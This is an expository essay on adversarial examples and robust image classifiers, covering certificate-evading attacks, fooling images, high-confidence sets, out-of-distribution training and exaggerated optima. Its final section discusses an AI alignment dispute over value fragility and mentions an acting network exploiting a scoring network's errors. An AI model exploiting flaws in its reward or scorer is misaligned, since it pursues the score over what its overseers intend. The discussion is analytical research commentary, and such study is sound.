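On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger radii on average than natural ones. Ghiasi and colleagues state this as a general result, but on ImageNet the radii were about equal at the lowest noise level and clearly smaller at the other two. The ImageNet attack tried only ten target classes to save computing time, and it might have found larger radii with all 999 wrong classes. In these results, a small radius is some indication that an ImageNet image has been attacked, but an unusually large radius is no evidence that a CIFAR-10 image is natural.

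The certificates remain valid because the attack moves out of the region that the original certificate covers. Suppose the natural image $x$ has the right label and radius $r$, and the altered image $x'$ has a wrong label and radius $r'$. Every image within $r$ of $x$ gets the right label, and every image within $r'$ of $x'$ gets the wrong one. No image can get both, so the two balls cannot overlap, which means that

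$$\|x - x'\|_2 \ge r + r'.$$

With the average CIFAR-10 radii for σ = 0.5, the two images must be at least 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12 apart, or about 5/255 per value if the difference is spread evenly over the image. Both certificates are correct, and an altered image can easily be this far from the original and still look like it.

The evidence that the images keep their appearance consists of published examples, such as a black swan that the classifier labels as a hook. Ghiasi and colleagues report no survey, and their penalties discourage visible changes without forbidding them, so the success rates probably include some images that people would find odd. However, a few clear cases are enough to reject the general idea that a certificate shows a label is correct.

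The Shadow Attack still worked when the smoothed classifier was also trained on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, this training raised the average certified radius of natural images to 0.60, but that of the attack images was still higher, at 0.65. The attack also worked on a different kind of certificate, which calculates how far a small L-infinity change to the input could shift the values in each layer of the network. With a limit of 8/255, the larger networks certified this way gave a correct and certified answer for 29% of natural images, on average, and a wrong but certified answer for 33% of attacked ones.

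Santurkar and colleagues changed photographs to raise the score of another class, and the images came to resemble that class. Ghiasi and colleagues' Shadow Attack also raises the score of another class, with changes well beyond the certified radius, but its images still resemble the original class. The two studies used different networks and different searches. Santurkar and colleagues let the image change freely along the gradient, while Ghiasi and colleagues penalized changes that would make a new object appear. Whether a search that allows large changes produces a picture of the target class therefore depends partly on what it optimizes besides the class score.

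Cullen and colleagues argue that people misread certificates because researchers describe the radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image that the classifier labels differently. If the classifier mislabeled the original image, that nearest image may be one it labels correctly. Their example is a classifier that gives the same class a probability of 0.75 whatever the input. It receives a certificate for every image, even though its labels carry no information.

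Sharma and Chen had found something similar when they repeated Mądry and colleagues' MNIST training with larger budgets. The training worked with budgets up to 0.3, but at 0.4 and above, nearly every network scored 11.35%, both on unaltered digits and under attack. That is exactly the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, so these networks had apparently learned to label every image a 1.

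## What else does the model confidently place in the class?

The MNIST networks that labelled every image a 1 would have passed any test made up only of 1s. A class can be far too large even when its best members show no sign of it. To see what else a class contains, we have to look at its high-confidence set, which is all the inputs to which the model gives the class more than a chosen probability, such as 0.9. Several years before Mądry and colleagues trained their robust networks, researchers knew that the high-confidence sets of ordinary networks had very strange members.

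### Confident answers to meaningless images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated images for ordinary networks with an evolutionary algorithm, which needed no gradients. The algorithm kept the highest-scoring image so far for each class, altered one of these at random, and replaced the stored image for any class in which the altered image scored higher. In fewer than 50 generations, it had produced images for every digit, which an MNIST network classified as those digits with at least 99.99% confidence, though none of the images looked like digits.

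On ImageNet, the outcome depended on how the program represented an image. When it altered pixels independently, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99%. When it instead evolved small networks that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetric and repeating patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. On a website where people chose which images to breed, the same representation yielded pictures that people could name and that the ImageNet network often labelled similarly. The representation could therefore produce recognizable pictures, but selecting for the network's confidence did not lead the search to them.

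Many of the evolved images contained some features of their class. The "starfish" was orange on blue, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an image needs only the features that distinguish its class from the others to get a high score, not everything a real member has. They also retrained MNIST networks with the evolved images in an extra class for fooling images, but evolution still found new images that fooled the networks, even after many rounds of retraining.

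Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, gave a mathematical reason to expect such images. A ReLU network uses units that pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, and most image classifiers of the time were of this kind. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Suppose we multiply all the values of an image $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. From some point on, $\alpha x$ stays in the same region, where

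$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k.$$

The logit of the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ leads the others by a margin that grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so that class's softmax probability approaches 1. If its lead over another class grows by 0.5 per unit of $\alpha$, the lead is about 10 at $\alpha = 20$, which makes the other class about 22,000 times less probable. The proof assumes only a mild condition on the weights and does not depend on how the network was trained, so the result also applies to adversarially trained networks.

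Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. But Hein and colleagues also scaled up uniform noise until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then clipped the values to between 0 and 1. The network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the clipped images.

### A classifier that compares an image with its own drawings

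Schott and colleagues found that the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was still confident about unrecognizable images. They argue that such images are hard to prevent in an ordinary classifier because training gives little control over its outputs for inputs far from the data.

Their alternative, called analysis by synthesis, trains a separate generative model for each digit. Each one turns a short code into a drawing of its digit. To classify an image $x$, the program searches each model for the code whose drawing best matches it, trying 8,000 random codes and then improving the best one by gradient descent. This gives a score $\ell_y(x)$ for each digit $y$, which falls with the squared distance between the image and the drawing. The probabilities are

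$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y(x)} + \eta}{\sum_c \left(e^{\alpha \ell_c(x)} + \eta\right)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a scale factor and $\eta$ a small constant.

The constant $\eta$ handles images that match no digit. An image of static may fit drawings of an 8 slightly less badly than drawings of other digits, and without $\eta$ the exponentials could turn that difference into near certainty. With $\eta$, all ten exponentials become negligible beside the constant, and each digit gets a probability of about 10%. Schott and colleagues also tried adding the constant to ordinary networks, where it did not help. The theorem of Hein and colleagues suggests that this is because an ordinary network's logits need not all be low far from the data.

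The new model was 99.0% accurate and gave no confident answers away from the data. The median L2 change needed to fool it was 2.3, compared with 1.4 for the adversarially trained network, and the changed digits often looked like something between two digits. It was much weaker in the L-infinity norm, with 8% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network. Its search for codes also blocks ordinary gradients, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made it harder to attack. Its success did not carry over to photographs, since a preliminary version was only 54% accurate on CIFAR-10.

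### How widely the high-confidence set spreads

Single strange images prove that a high-confidence set contains errors, but not how many. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli tried to measure the whole set in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They call it the perceptual manifold and define it for a class $c$ as

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\},$$

where $D$ is the number of input values, 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

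To sample the set, they draw every value of a starting image uniformly between 0 and 1, follow the gradient of $\log p(c \mid x)$ upwards, cut off values outside the allowed range after each step, and stop as soon as the probability exceeds 0.9. They collected a million samples this way and computed their covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ give the variance along each independent direction. The participation ratio,

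$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

then counts the directions that matter. If the samples vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 10. If one direction accounts for nearly all the variance, $d$ is close to 1.

The study covered 18 CIFAR-10 networks, and the table shows four of them, with accuracy under attack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

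| Accuracy under attack | Participation ratio | Recognizable samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (standard network) | About 3,060 | None |
| 43% | From 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | None |
| 60% | 289 (horse) and 307 (dog) for the recognizable classes | Horse, dog |
| 71% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog) and 140 (horse) for the recognizable classes | Deer, dog, horse |

Photographs of a single CIFAR-10 class have a participation ratio, or effective number of dimensions, of about 10. For the most robust networks, the ratio averaged about 250 over the ten classes, so even these networks spread a class over many more directions than photographs do. Only their lowest-dimensional classes gave samples that looked like the class. The researchers judged the resemblance themselves.

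Salvatore and colleagues argue that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a network must accept exponentially more images than people would. They also connect dimension with vulnerability to attacks. Two random images differ by a squared distance of 1/6 per value on average, or 512 in total. If a class filled a flat, $d$-dimensional slice of the $D$-dimensional image space, moving within the slice could remove the difference in at most $d$ directions, so a random image would be at a squared distance of at least $(D-d)/6$ from the class on average. This is about 510 for a slice with 10 dimensions and only 2 for one with 3,060. An attacker would therefore usually find a member of a high-dimensional class close to any image. Consistent with this, the search had to travel further from noise for networks with lower participation ratios.

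The pattern also held on ImageNet with a threshold of 0.8. For a standard ResNet-50, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. Samples from the more robust networks began to show textures and parts of objects.

### How much of the dimension is left over from the noise?

Each sample starts as noise and changes only until it reaches the threshold, so the measurement may partly describe the starting images. For the standard network it describes almost nothing else. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about

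$$\frac{3072}{1 + 3072/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 3063,$$

because sampling error makes the estimated variances slightly unequal. The measured 3,060 is barely different. On ImageNet, the same calculation gives about 130,800 for noise alone, which again leaves little room between the seeds and the reported figure.

The finding about standard networks still holds. The search barely changed the noise images it started from, so nearly every noise image has a close neighbour that the network confidently calls a cat. But the participation ratio adds little to that observation, and it is not strictly a dimension. A network's probabilities change continuously, so if an image scores above 0.9, all sufficiently similar images do too. Every non-empty high-confidence set therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions, even for a network that agreed perfectly with people. The comparison with photographs is also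 uneven, because people recognize dogs in drawings, in odd colours and through static, whereas the figure of 10 comes only from the photographs in a data set.

CLIP gives another reason for caution. Salvatore and colleagues ran the same kind of search for images matching a caption and got participation ratios above 135,000 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and about the same for a string of random letters. The similar ratios fit their view that CLIP's sets fill nearly the whole space whatever the caption, but they would also be expected if the measurement mostly reflects the seeds. The images are more informative because they looked like noise yet matched their captions with a similarity of at least 0.6, about twice what real photographs get for a vague caption.

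With robust networks, the search travels much further, and it is harder to say how much noise survives. Suppose the meaningful differences between samples lie in 10 directions, as they do for photographs, and leftover static varies equally in all 3,072. If static makes up half the total variance, the participation ratio is about 40. If it makes up four fifths, the ratio is about 230, close to the 250 of the most robust networks. Static could make up that much of the variance even if every sample showed a clear deer, because covariance measures only how samples differ. If the search added the same deer each time, all the variance would come from static.

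The distances suggest, however, that much of the static disappears. In the most robust networks, the squared distance between seed and sample was about 600, which is more than the squared distance between two unrelated noise images. A search that shifted every value up or down by the same amount would need shifts of about 0.56 to move that far. Shifts that large would push more than half the values to 0 or 1, erasing the static in them. But the samples from robust networks still had relatively more fine detail than photographs, as one would expect if some static remained. Leftover static probably accounts for some of the 250 dimensions, but we can't tell how many from the published figures.

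The search stops at a confidence of 0.9, which is high for robust CIFAR-10 networks. They give only 60% to 70% to photographs that they classify correctly, so they are more confident about the samples than about typical real members of the class. An unrecognizable sample is therefore a serious error, even if a longer search would have turned it into an image of a dog.

The fixed threshold makes the comparison between networks less fair. Standard networks often give photographs a confidence of 0.95 or more, while robust networks give them much less than the 0.9 required of a sample. The search on a robust network therefore has to go further, which would lower the participation ratio even if the two networks' concepts were equally good. A fairer test would set each network's threshold at its own median confidence for photographs. This would probably admit more noise-like images into the robust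 networks' sets, which would weaken the link between robustness and dimension but strengthen the conclusion that robust networks accept too much.

### Why did other searches find recognizable images?

Santurkar and colleagues obtained recognizable CIFAR-10 images from a network trained with an L2 budget of only 0.5. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, tested a network that the same MIT laboratory had trained with the same budget. Its accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 was 29.6%, well below the 43% of the network from which Salvatore and colleagues got no recognizable images. So greater robustness can't explain why the synthesis experiments worked.

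Augustin and colleagues also compared the network's confidence in CIFAR-10 photographs with its confidence in uniform noise. Given a random photograph and a random noise image, the network is more confident about the photograph only 46.1% of the time, so it tends to be slightly more confident about noise than about real members of its classes. A search that starts from noise and stops at 0.9 confidence may therefore change the image very little. Evidently, the same kind of network that produces a recognizable dog from one starting image can classify static with high confidence when the search starts elsewhere.

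This does not happen with every robust network. Augustin and colleagues trained one with the same budget but stronger data augmentation (more random variation in the training images), and the figure rose to 83.2%. It was 95.9% for the MIT laboratory's network on restricted ImageNet.

The synthesis experiments differed from the noise experiments in at least three ways. They drew their seeds from a Gaussian fitted to the target class, so the seeds had smooth areas of plausible colour and much less fine static. They ran each search for a set number of steps instead of stopping at a threshold. They also used networks trained with the L2 norm, while Salvatore and colleagues chose theirs from a leaderboard for L-infinity robustness. Augustin and colleagues note that L2 training in particular tends to give large perturbations the features of the predicted class.

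One experiment could separate these explanations by running searches on both an L2-trained and an L-infinity-trained network. The seeds would come from uniform noise, a Gaussian fitted to the target class, and a Gaussian fitted to another class. Half the searches would stop at 0.9, and the rest would run for a fixed number of steps. People who did not know the target would then name what they saw in each finished image, and in the difference between that image and its seed.

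- If early stopping is the cause, longer searches from noise should give recognizable images.
- If the search adds class features but static hides them, people should be able to name the change alone.
- If the seed supplies what people recognize, seeds from another class should fail.
- If the training norm is the cause, the L2-trained network should do better from every seed.

Existing results suggest that the seed need not contain the target class. On restricted ImageNet, Santurkar and colleagues turned photographs of one class into images of another, and Engstrom and colleagues produced recognizable features starting from noise. Salvatore and colleagues started some searches from photographs of other classes, but only to measure the distance travelled, which was slightly shorter than from noise.

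Whatever this experiment finds, the high-confidence sets still contain unrecognizable samples. So for nearly all the classes and networks in the study, it is false that every high-scoring input is recognizable. It could still be true that most searches produce recognizable images when they start from seeds like those used in the synthesis experiments.

### Training for low confidence away from the data

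If a network confidently classifies static because nothing in training discouraged it, the obvious remedy is to train it on noise. Hein and colleagues added smoothed noise images to the training data and penalized confident predictions on them. In a stronger version, which they call adversarial confidence enhanced training, they first used PGD to alter each noise image, within an L-infinity budget of 0.3, to make the network as confident as possible. They then trained the network to be less confident on the altered image. The table gives their CIFAR-10 networks' average confidence in the top class.

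| Images | Ordinary training | Low confidence on noise | Low confidence on worst nearby noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Training on plain noise stopped the networks from confidently classifying plain noise, but it barely helped once a search could alter the noise. Adversarial training on noise worked against the search too, with no loss of accuracy. Neither method changed the networks' confidence in CIFAR-100 photographs, which show other kinds of objects, so a network can learn that noise belongs to no class and still confidently misclassify a picture of something else.

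Augustin and colleagues therefore replaced noise with a large, varied collection of small photographs and combined this training with ordinary adversarial training. Their method, RATIO, minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon_i} L(x+\delta, y) \; + \; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{u} \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon_o} L(u+\delta, \text{uniform}),$$

where $x$ is a training image with label $y$ and $u$ is an unrelated image. The added term searches around the unrelated image for the point at which the network's answer is furthest from equal probabilities for all classes, then trains the network to give equal probabilities there. On CIFAR-10 the budgets were 0.25 around training images and 1 around unrelated ones.

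The last three columns of the next table show how often a network is more confident about a random CIFAR-10 photograph than about a random image of another kind. "After search" means an attack first altered the other image, within an L2 distance of 1, to make the network as confident as possible. JEM is an energy-based model, a type of classifier that also learns which images are plausible.

| Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 | Uniform noise | Uniform noise, after search | CIFAR-100, after search |
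|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 95.0% | 9.4% | 0.0% |
| Robust, from MIT | 90.8% | 69.3% | 46.1% | 20.7% | 47.9% |
| Robust, from Augustin and colleagues | 90.8% | 70.4% | 83.2% | 62.0% | 48.5% |
| JEM | 92.8% | 40.5% | 11.8% | 2.5% | 19.2% |
| RATIO | 93.5% | 70.5% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 73.0% |

RATIO was about as robust as adversarial training with twice its budget, more accurate on unaltered images and far better at rejecting noise. Yet when Augustin and colleagues started from CIFAR-10 photographs and raised the score of a chosen class, RATIO and their own adversarially trained network produced very similar pictures, with pointed ears for cats and wheels for cars. Nobody could tell from these optima which network was also confident about noise. When they started from unrelated images instead, the adversarially trained network became confident before strong class features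 were visible, whereas RATIO's confidence generally rose only after such features had appeared.

The results for CIFAR-100 are harder to interpret. Augustin and colleagues saw class features emerge at an L2 distance of 1, so some altered images may really have begun to look like a CIFAR-10 class, in which case the network would be right to become more confident. The tested distance is also short compared with the distance of about 24 that the searches of Salvatore and colleagues covered on the most robust networks. None of their 18 networks was trained with RATIO. Sampling RATIO's high-confidence set from noise, as they did for their networks, would directly test whether the set has shrunk or only moved further away.

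### Energy-based adversarial training

A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. Adding 5 to every logit changes nothing, so the overall level is free to carry other information. Joint energy-based models, or JEMs, use it to express how plausible an image is. They define the energy

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_y e^{z_y(x)}$$

and treat images with low energy as probable. A single logit then combines two terms,

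$$z_y(x) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x) + \text{constant}.$$

The gradient of $\log p(x)$, which pulls an image towards more plausible ones, is the part that a search on an ordinary classifier lacks.

Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images the model generates. The original JEM generates these images by following the energy gradient downhill with a little added noise. Its designers said it did not confidently classify nonsensical images. Augustin and colleagues could not confirm this, and their figure of 11.8% for uniform noise is strong evidence against it.

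The method is also fragile. *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (Knopov, 2026) reproduced the original accuracy to within a few hundredths of a percentage point in the better of two runs, but both runs and two more with a modified sampler collapsed after 115 to 132 passes through the data. Shortly before the collapse, the energy separated CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers only slightly better than chance (57% and 61% on the scale used in the table above). In one run this separation appeared and disappeared during training.

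Adversarial training offers a more stable way to generate the images. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) interprets the PGD attack in ordinary adversarial training as a biased way of sampling from an energy-based model, which would help explain why robust classifiers can generate images at all. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, build on this connection. Their program starts from unrelated images, or from pure noise, and uses PGD to lower the energy step by step. Training then teaches the network to tell the results from real photographs by minimizing

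$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}} \log \sigma(-E(x)) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}} \log\big(1 - \sigma(-E(x))\big),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Ordinary adversarial training of the class labels continues alongside.

This partly answers the objection that nobody can label all the strange inputs far from the data. The search finds the inputs that the network currently scores as most plausible, and training treats them as "not real", so no person has to label them. RATIO also searches around unrelated images, but only within a fixed distance and only to lower the network's confidence there.

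The pictures improved greatly. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score means a closer match. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) reports a score of 85.12 for CIFAR-10 images from a single robust classifier. Knopov's JEM scored 52.9 when it started from uniform noise, and Knopov cites a score of about 9 for the method of Yin and colleagues. On ImageNet, at 256 by 256 pixels, the largest model from Yin and colleagues matched VAR-d16, a specialized image generator, and did better than several diffusion models.

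*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) observes that adversarial training brings the energies of real and attacked images closer together, while JEMs do the same for real and generated images. Its method aligns the energies of all three by searching for attacked images with high energy and training the network to lower it. How generative to make a model is an open question, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds the best alignment with people between the generative and discriminative extremes.

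A model can produce better pictures and assign them lower energies without having a smaller high-confidence set. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their energy function learns which images can occur, not how probable each one is. An image can also have both high energy and a high class probability. If an image of static gets a logit of −20 for "dog" and −40 for each of the other nine classes, its energy is 20, which marks it as implausible, yet the network gives "dog" a probability of almost exactly 1, so the image stays in the high-confidence set. To benefit from the energy, a user has to reject high-energy images before reading the class probability, or use the logit as the score. A search for errors would then have to find images that pass both tests and still don't look like dogs to people.

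## Why are the optima exaggerated, even when the concept is right?

Even if energy-based training and similar methods succeeded in keeping every input that isn't a dog out of the "dog" class, a search for the highest dog score could still return an image unlike any real dog. The score measures how strongly an image favours "dog" over the other classes. A photograph of an ordinary dog scores well, but a picture with three snouts may score higher, because each snout is further evidence against "cat" and "truck".

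### A perfect classifier with an extreme optimum

An example with one input value shows that this can happen without any error in the classifier. Suppose two classes are equally common. In the lower class, the value $x$ has a normal distribution with mean −1, and in the upper class it has a normal distribution with mean +1. Both have a variance of 1. The best possible classifier compares the two densities at $x$, and its log-odds for the upper class are

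$$\log\frac{p(+ \mid x)}{p(- \mid x)} = \frac{(x+1)^2 - (x-1)^2}{2} = 2x.$$

The log-odds keep rising as $x$ grows, so the optimum lies at the upper edge of the range the search allows. But the density of the upper class peaks at $x = 1$ and then falls.

| $x$ | Probability of the upper class | Density of the upper class, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
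| 3 | 0.998 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.999994 | 0.000004 |

If the range ends at 6, the search returns 6, although only about one member of the upper class in 3.5 million has a value that high. The classifier is still right about this input, which is some 163,000 times as likely to come from the upper class as from the lower one. No classifier could do better on these two classes, so an exaggerated optimum doesn't prove that a model has learned the wrong concept.

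The gradient of the log-probability shrinks as the classifier becomes more certain, from 0.24 at $x = 1$ to about 0.00001 at $x = 6$. A search whose steps were proportional to the gradient would therefore almost stop. The synthesis method rescales each gradient to the same length, so it would keep taking steps of the same size until it reached the limit.

With several features, the search exaggerates some more than others. Suppose the features are independent, each with variance 1, and feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ in one class and $-\mu_i$ in the other. The log-odds are then $2\sum_i \mu_i x_i$, and a search with L2 budget $\varepsilon$ from the seed $x_0$ ends at

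$$x_0 + \varepsilon\,\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|_2}.$$

If $\mu_i$ is 1 for the pointedness of the ears, 0.5 for the length of the muzzle and 0 for the colour of the fur, the search changes the ears twice as much as the muzzle and does not change the fur colour. Caricaturists similarly enlarge whatever distinguishes a face from others. A caricatured optimum is a recognizable optimum whose class features are exaggerated in this way beyond anything in real examples.

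An exaggerated optimum can sometimes reflect a mistake by the classifier, though. The classifier is right about $x = 6$ only because every input belongs to one of the two classes. Suppose instead that 1% of inputs belong to neither class and are spread evenly between −10 and 10. Members of the upper class are so rare at 6 that an input there now has only a 0.15% chance of being one. The best classifier's probability for the upper class peaks at about $x = 2.5$, where it reaches 98.6% and the class's density is still about a third of its maximum. If a classifier can answer "neither", its optimum should be only mildly exaggerated, and it would be wrong to confidently assign an input at 6 to the upper class.

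If people still see a dog in an exaggerated optimum, the network has put the image in the right class, however odd the dog looks. But if the search has gone so far that people see only a pattern of fur and eyes, the network is wrong to classify it as a dog. Training gave it no chance to learn to avoid this error, because ImageNet networks have to choose among their 1,000 classes and their training data include no images labelled "none of these".

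### What the quality scores measure

Santurkar and colleagues scored their synthesized images with two standard measures that respond very differently to exaggeration. Both use Inception, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The Inception Score is

$$\exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}\right),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is Inception's prediction for a generated image and $p(y)$ is its average prediction over all of them. The score is high if Inception is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. It ranges from 1 to the number of classes, and the formula contains no comparison with real photographs.

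The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, does make that comparison. It takes the activations in one of Inception's late layers for a set of real images and a set of generated ones, and computes the mean $m$ and covariance $S$ of each set. The distance is

$$\|m_r - m_g\|_2^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(S_r + S_g - 2(S_r S_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated. The distance is zero when the means and covariances agree.

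In the example with two classes, the optima of a perfect classifier beat real inputs on Inception Score but do badly on FID. Here the perfect classifier replaces Inception, and $x$ itself serves as the activation. Real inputs have an Inception Score of about 1.4, because many of them lie near the boundary, where the classifier gives both classes substantial probability. A set of optima, half at −6 and half at 6, scores almost exactly 2, the maximum for two classes. But the real inputs have a variance of 2 and the optima a variance of 36, so the FID of the optima is $(6 - 1.41)^2$, or about 21, while a fresh sample of real inputs would score close to 0.

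The synthesized ImageNet images show the same pattern. Their FID was 36.0, compared with 7.4 for BigGAN, a generative adversarial network. The table gives the Inception Scores, including one for WGAN-GP, an older generative adversarial network.

| Images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN | 9.2 | 233.1 |
| WGAN-GP | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

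Santurkar and colleagues attribute their high Inception Score to the samples being adversarial examples. They say BigGAN has a better FID because it was trained to produce images that a second network could not distinguish from real ones.

Exaggerated features would also make Inception confident, and the scores can't separate this explanation from the paper's. The results also don't fully match the example, since real photographs still had the highest Inception Score on ImageNet and the robust classifier had the lowest on CIFAR-10. Image size matters too. BigGAN's images were 256 pixels on a side and the robust classifier's were 224, and BigGAN scored only 166.5 at 128 pixels. A high FID can also come from faults unrelated to exaggeration, such as traces of the blocky seeds. The scores fit the idea that optima are caricatures, but the pictures are better evidence for it.

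### Several solar dishes in one picture

Some of the clearest pictures come from classifiers that are robust for a different reason. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, repeated the synthesis experiments with randomized smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of an image. They used a ResNet-50 that had learned from noisy ImageNet photographs, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$. The search looked for

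$$\underset{\|x - x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max} \; \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\left[z_t(x + u)\right],$$

the image within the budget that has the highest average logit for the target class $t$ once noise is added. They estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies. They chose the logit because it gave more convincing pictures than the cross-entropy did.

With a budget of 40, searches on a network made robust without adversarial training gave photographs coherent features of the target class. Searches on an adversarially trained network did the same, while searches on an ordinary network only made the photographs noisier. Starting from random images drawn from a Gaussian fitted to the class also worked. This supports the view that recognizable optima result from robustness in general rather than from adversarial training in particular. The evidence is a set of published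 examples, many with randomly chosen photographs and target classes, and no one surveyed people about them.

Kaur and colleagues also report that their synthesized images often lack global coherence. The image for "solar dish", for instance, contains several overlapping dishes. This is likely because a ResNet-50 averages its features over all positions in the image before it computes the logits, so adding another dish in an empty corner raises the average. The network may also have learned no penalty for dishes that could not physically stand where they do, because training photographs rarely show such arrangements.

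The amount of noise made a visible difference. Kaur and colleagues compared smoothed classifiers with $\sigma$ at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. With the most noise, the search tended to paint a single, coherent object, and with the least it scattered features of the class over the picture. They offer no explanation, but noise does hide small features before large ones. If a patch differs from its surroundings by $c$ at each of $n$ values, how well any classifier can detect it depends on

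$$\frac{c\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}.$$

If $\sigma$ rises from 0.25 to 1, a patch with the same contrast has to cover 16 times as many pixel values to be equally detectable. Scattered eyes and ears would then add little to the score, but a whole animal would still raise it. More smoothing also makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary photographs.

A picture of five overlapping dishes still shows solar dishes, so the network's label is correct. The scattered features are harder to judge because they may exaggerate a sound concept, or the network may have learned that a dog is any collection of dog parts, which would be an error. One could test this by cutting photographs of dogs into pieces, rearranging the pieces, and checking whether the network still labels the results "dog" when people no longer do.

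### The dispute over the most face-like face

The difference between a typical member of a class and a maximal one is also central to a dispute in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile. In his view, an AI whose goals left out just one of them, such as the wish to avoid boredom, might fill the future with repeats of a single perfect moment.

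*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) replies that faces could be called fragile too, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet image generators that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. That is a mistake "a child drawing a face from memory" might make, just as a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. Grace once saw a generated face made of neon green goo, but expects that developers could make such failures very rare. Grace finds it plausible that an AI system that learned a person's values as well as current systems learn faces would act on them better than the person does.

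Critics answered that generating a face is the wrong comparison. One asked to be woken "when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". The faces in Grace's example came from a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images and a discriminator judges whether an image is a real photograph. The generator's faces look normal because it is trained to make images that resemble the training photographs. Finding the most face-like image would require searching for the image that the discriminator scores highest, which the critics expected to be grotesque. They argued that a powerful AI system would use its values in this second way, by searching for the plan it rates highest. One of them pointed out that someone who wants an excellent essay has little use for the most probable one.

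One reply from defenders of the analogy was that "the most face-like image" should mean the most probable face. A generator turns a list of random numbers into a face, and setting them all to zero, their most probable value, produced an ordinary face. In the example with two classes, this is like choosing $x = 1$, where the density peaks, while the critics meant $x = 6$, where the classifier is most certain. Both sides were right about the quantity they had in mind, so their disagreement was over which quantity a future AI system would maximize.

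Another reply was that nobody uses a discriminator to make faces, since everyone knows it works badly. The critics took this as support for their view, because the method fails for the reason that worried them. They added that some ways of training AI systems resemble this method, such as actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one network chooses actions and another scores them. If the scoring network stops learning from new labels, the acting network can start to exploit its errors.

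Someone also suggested that an image made to excite a person's face detection as strongly as possible would probably look unnatural too. If so, people are like the perfect classifier in that they know what a face is, but the image that maximizes their response still looks strange. This does them little harm, because they don't search for the strongest trigger when they make everyday choices, such as whom to befriend.

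The optima of robust classifiers are a close but imperfect test of the critics' prediction, because ImageNet has no class for human faces and a classifier differs from a discriminator. The prediction holds for ordinary networks, since the search ends in noise. But the same kind of search on a robust network produces images that people can name, with repeated or enlarged features, so the prediction looks too pessimistic for this kind of network. However, the synthesis searches were short, and far from a search for the highest-scoring image that exists.

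A later essay, *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, accepts Grace's point that learned systems rarely leave out a whole component. It adds that language models put English adjectives in the conventional order, though no one programmed the rule. The essay also expresses the hope that adversarial training could remove every error far from the training data. Even if it did, the optimum could still be exaggerated, as the two-class example shows.

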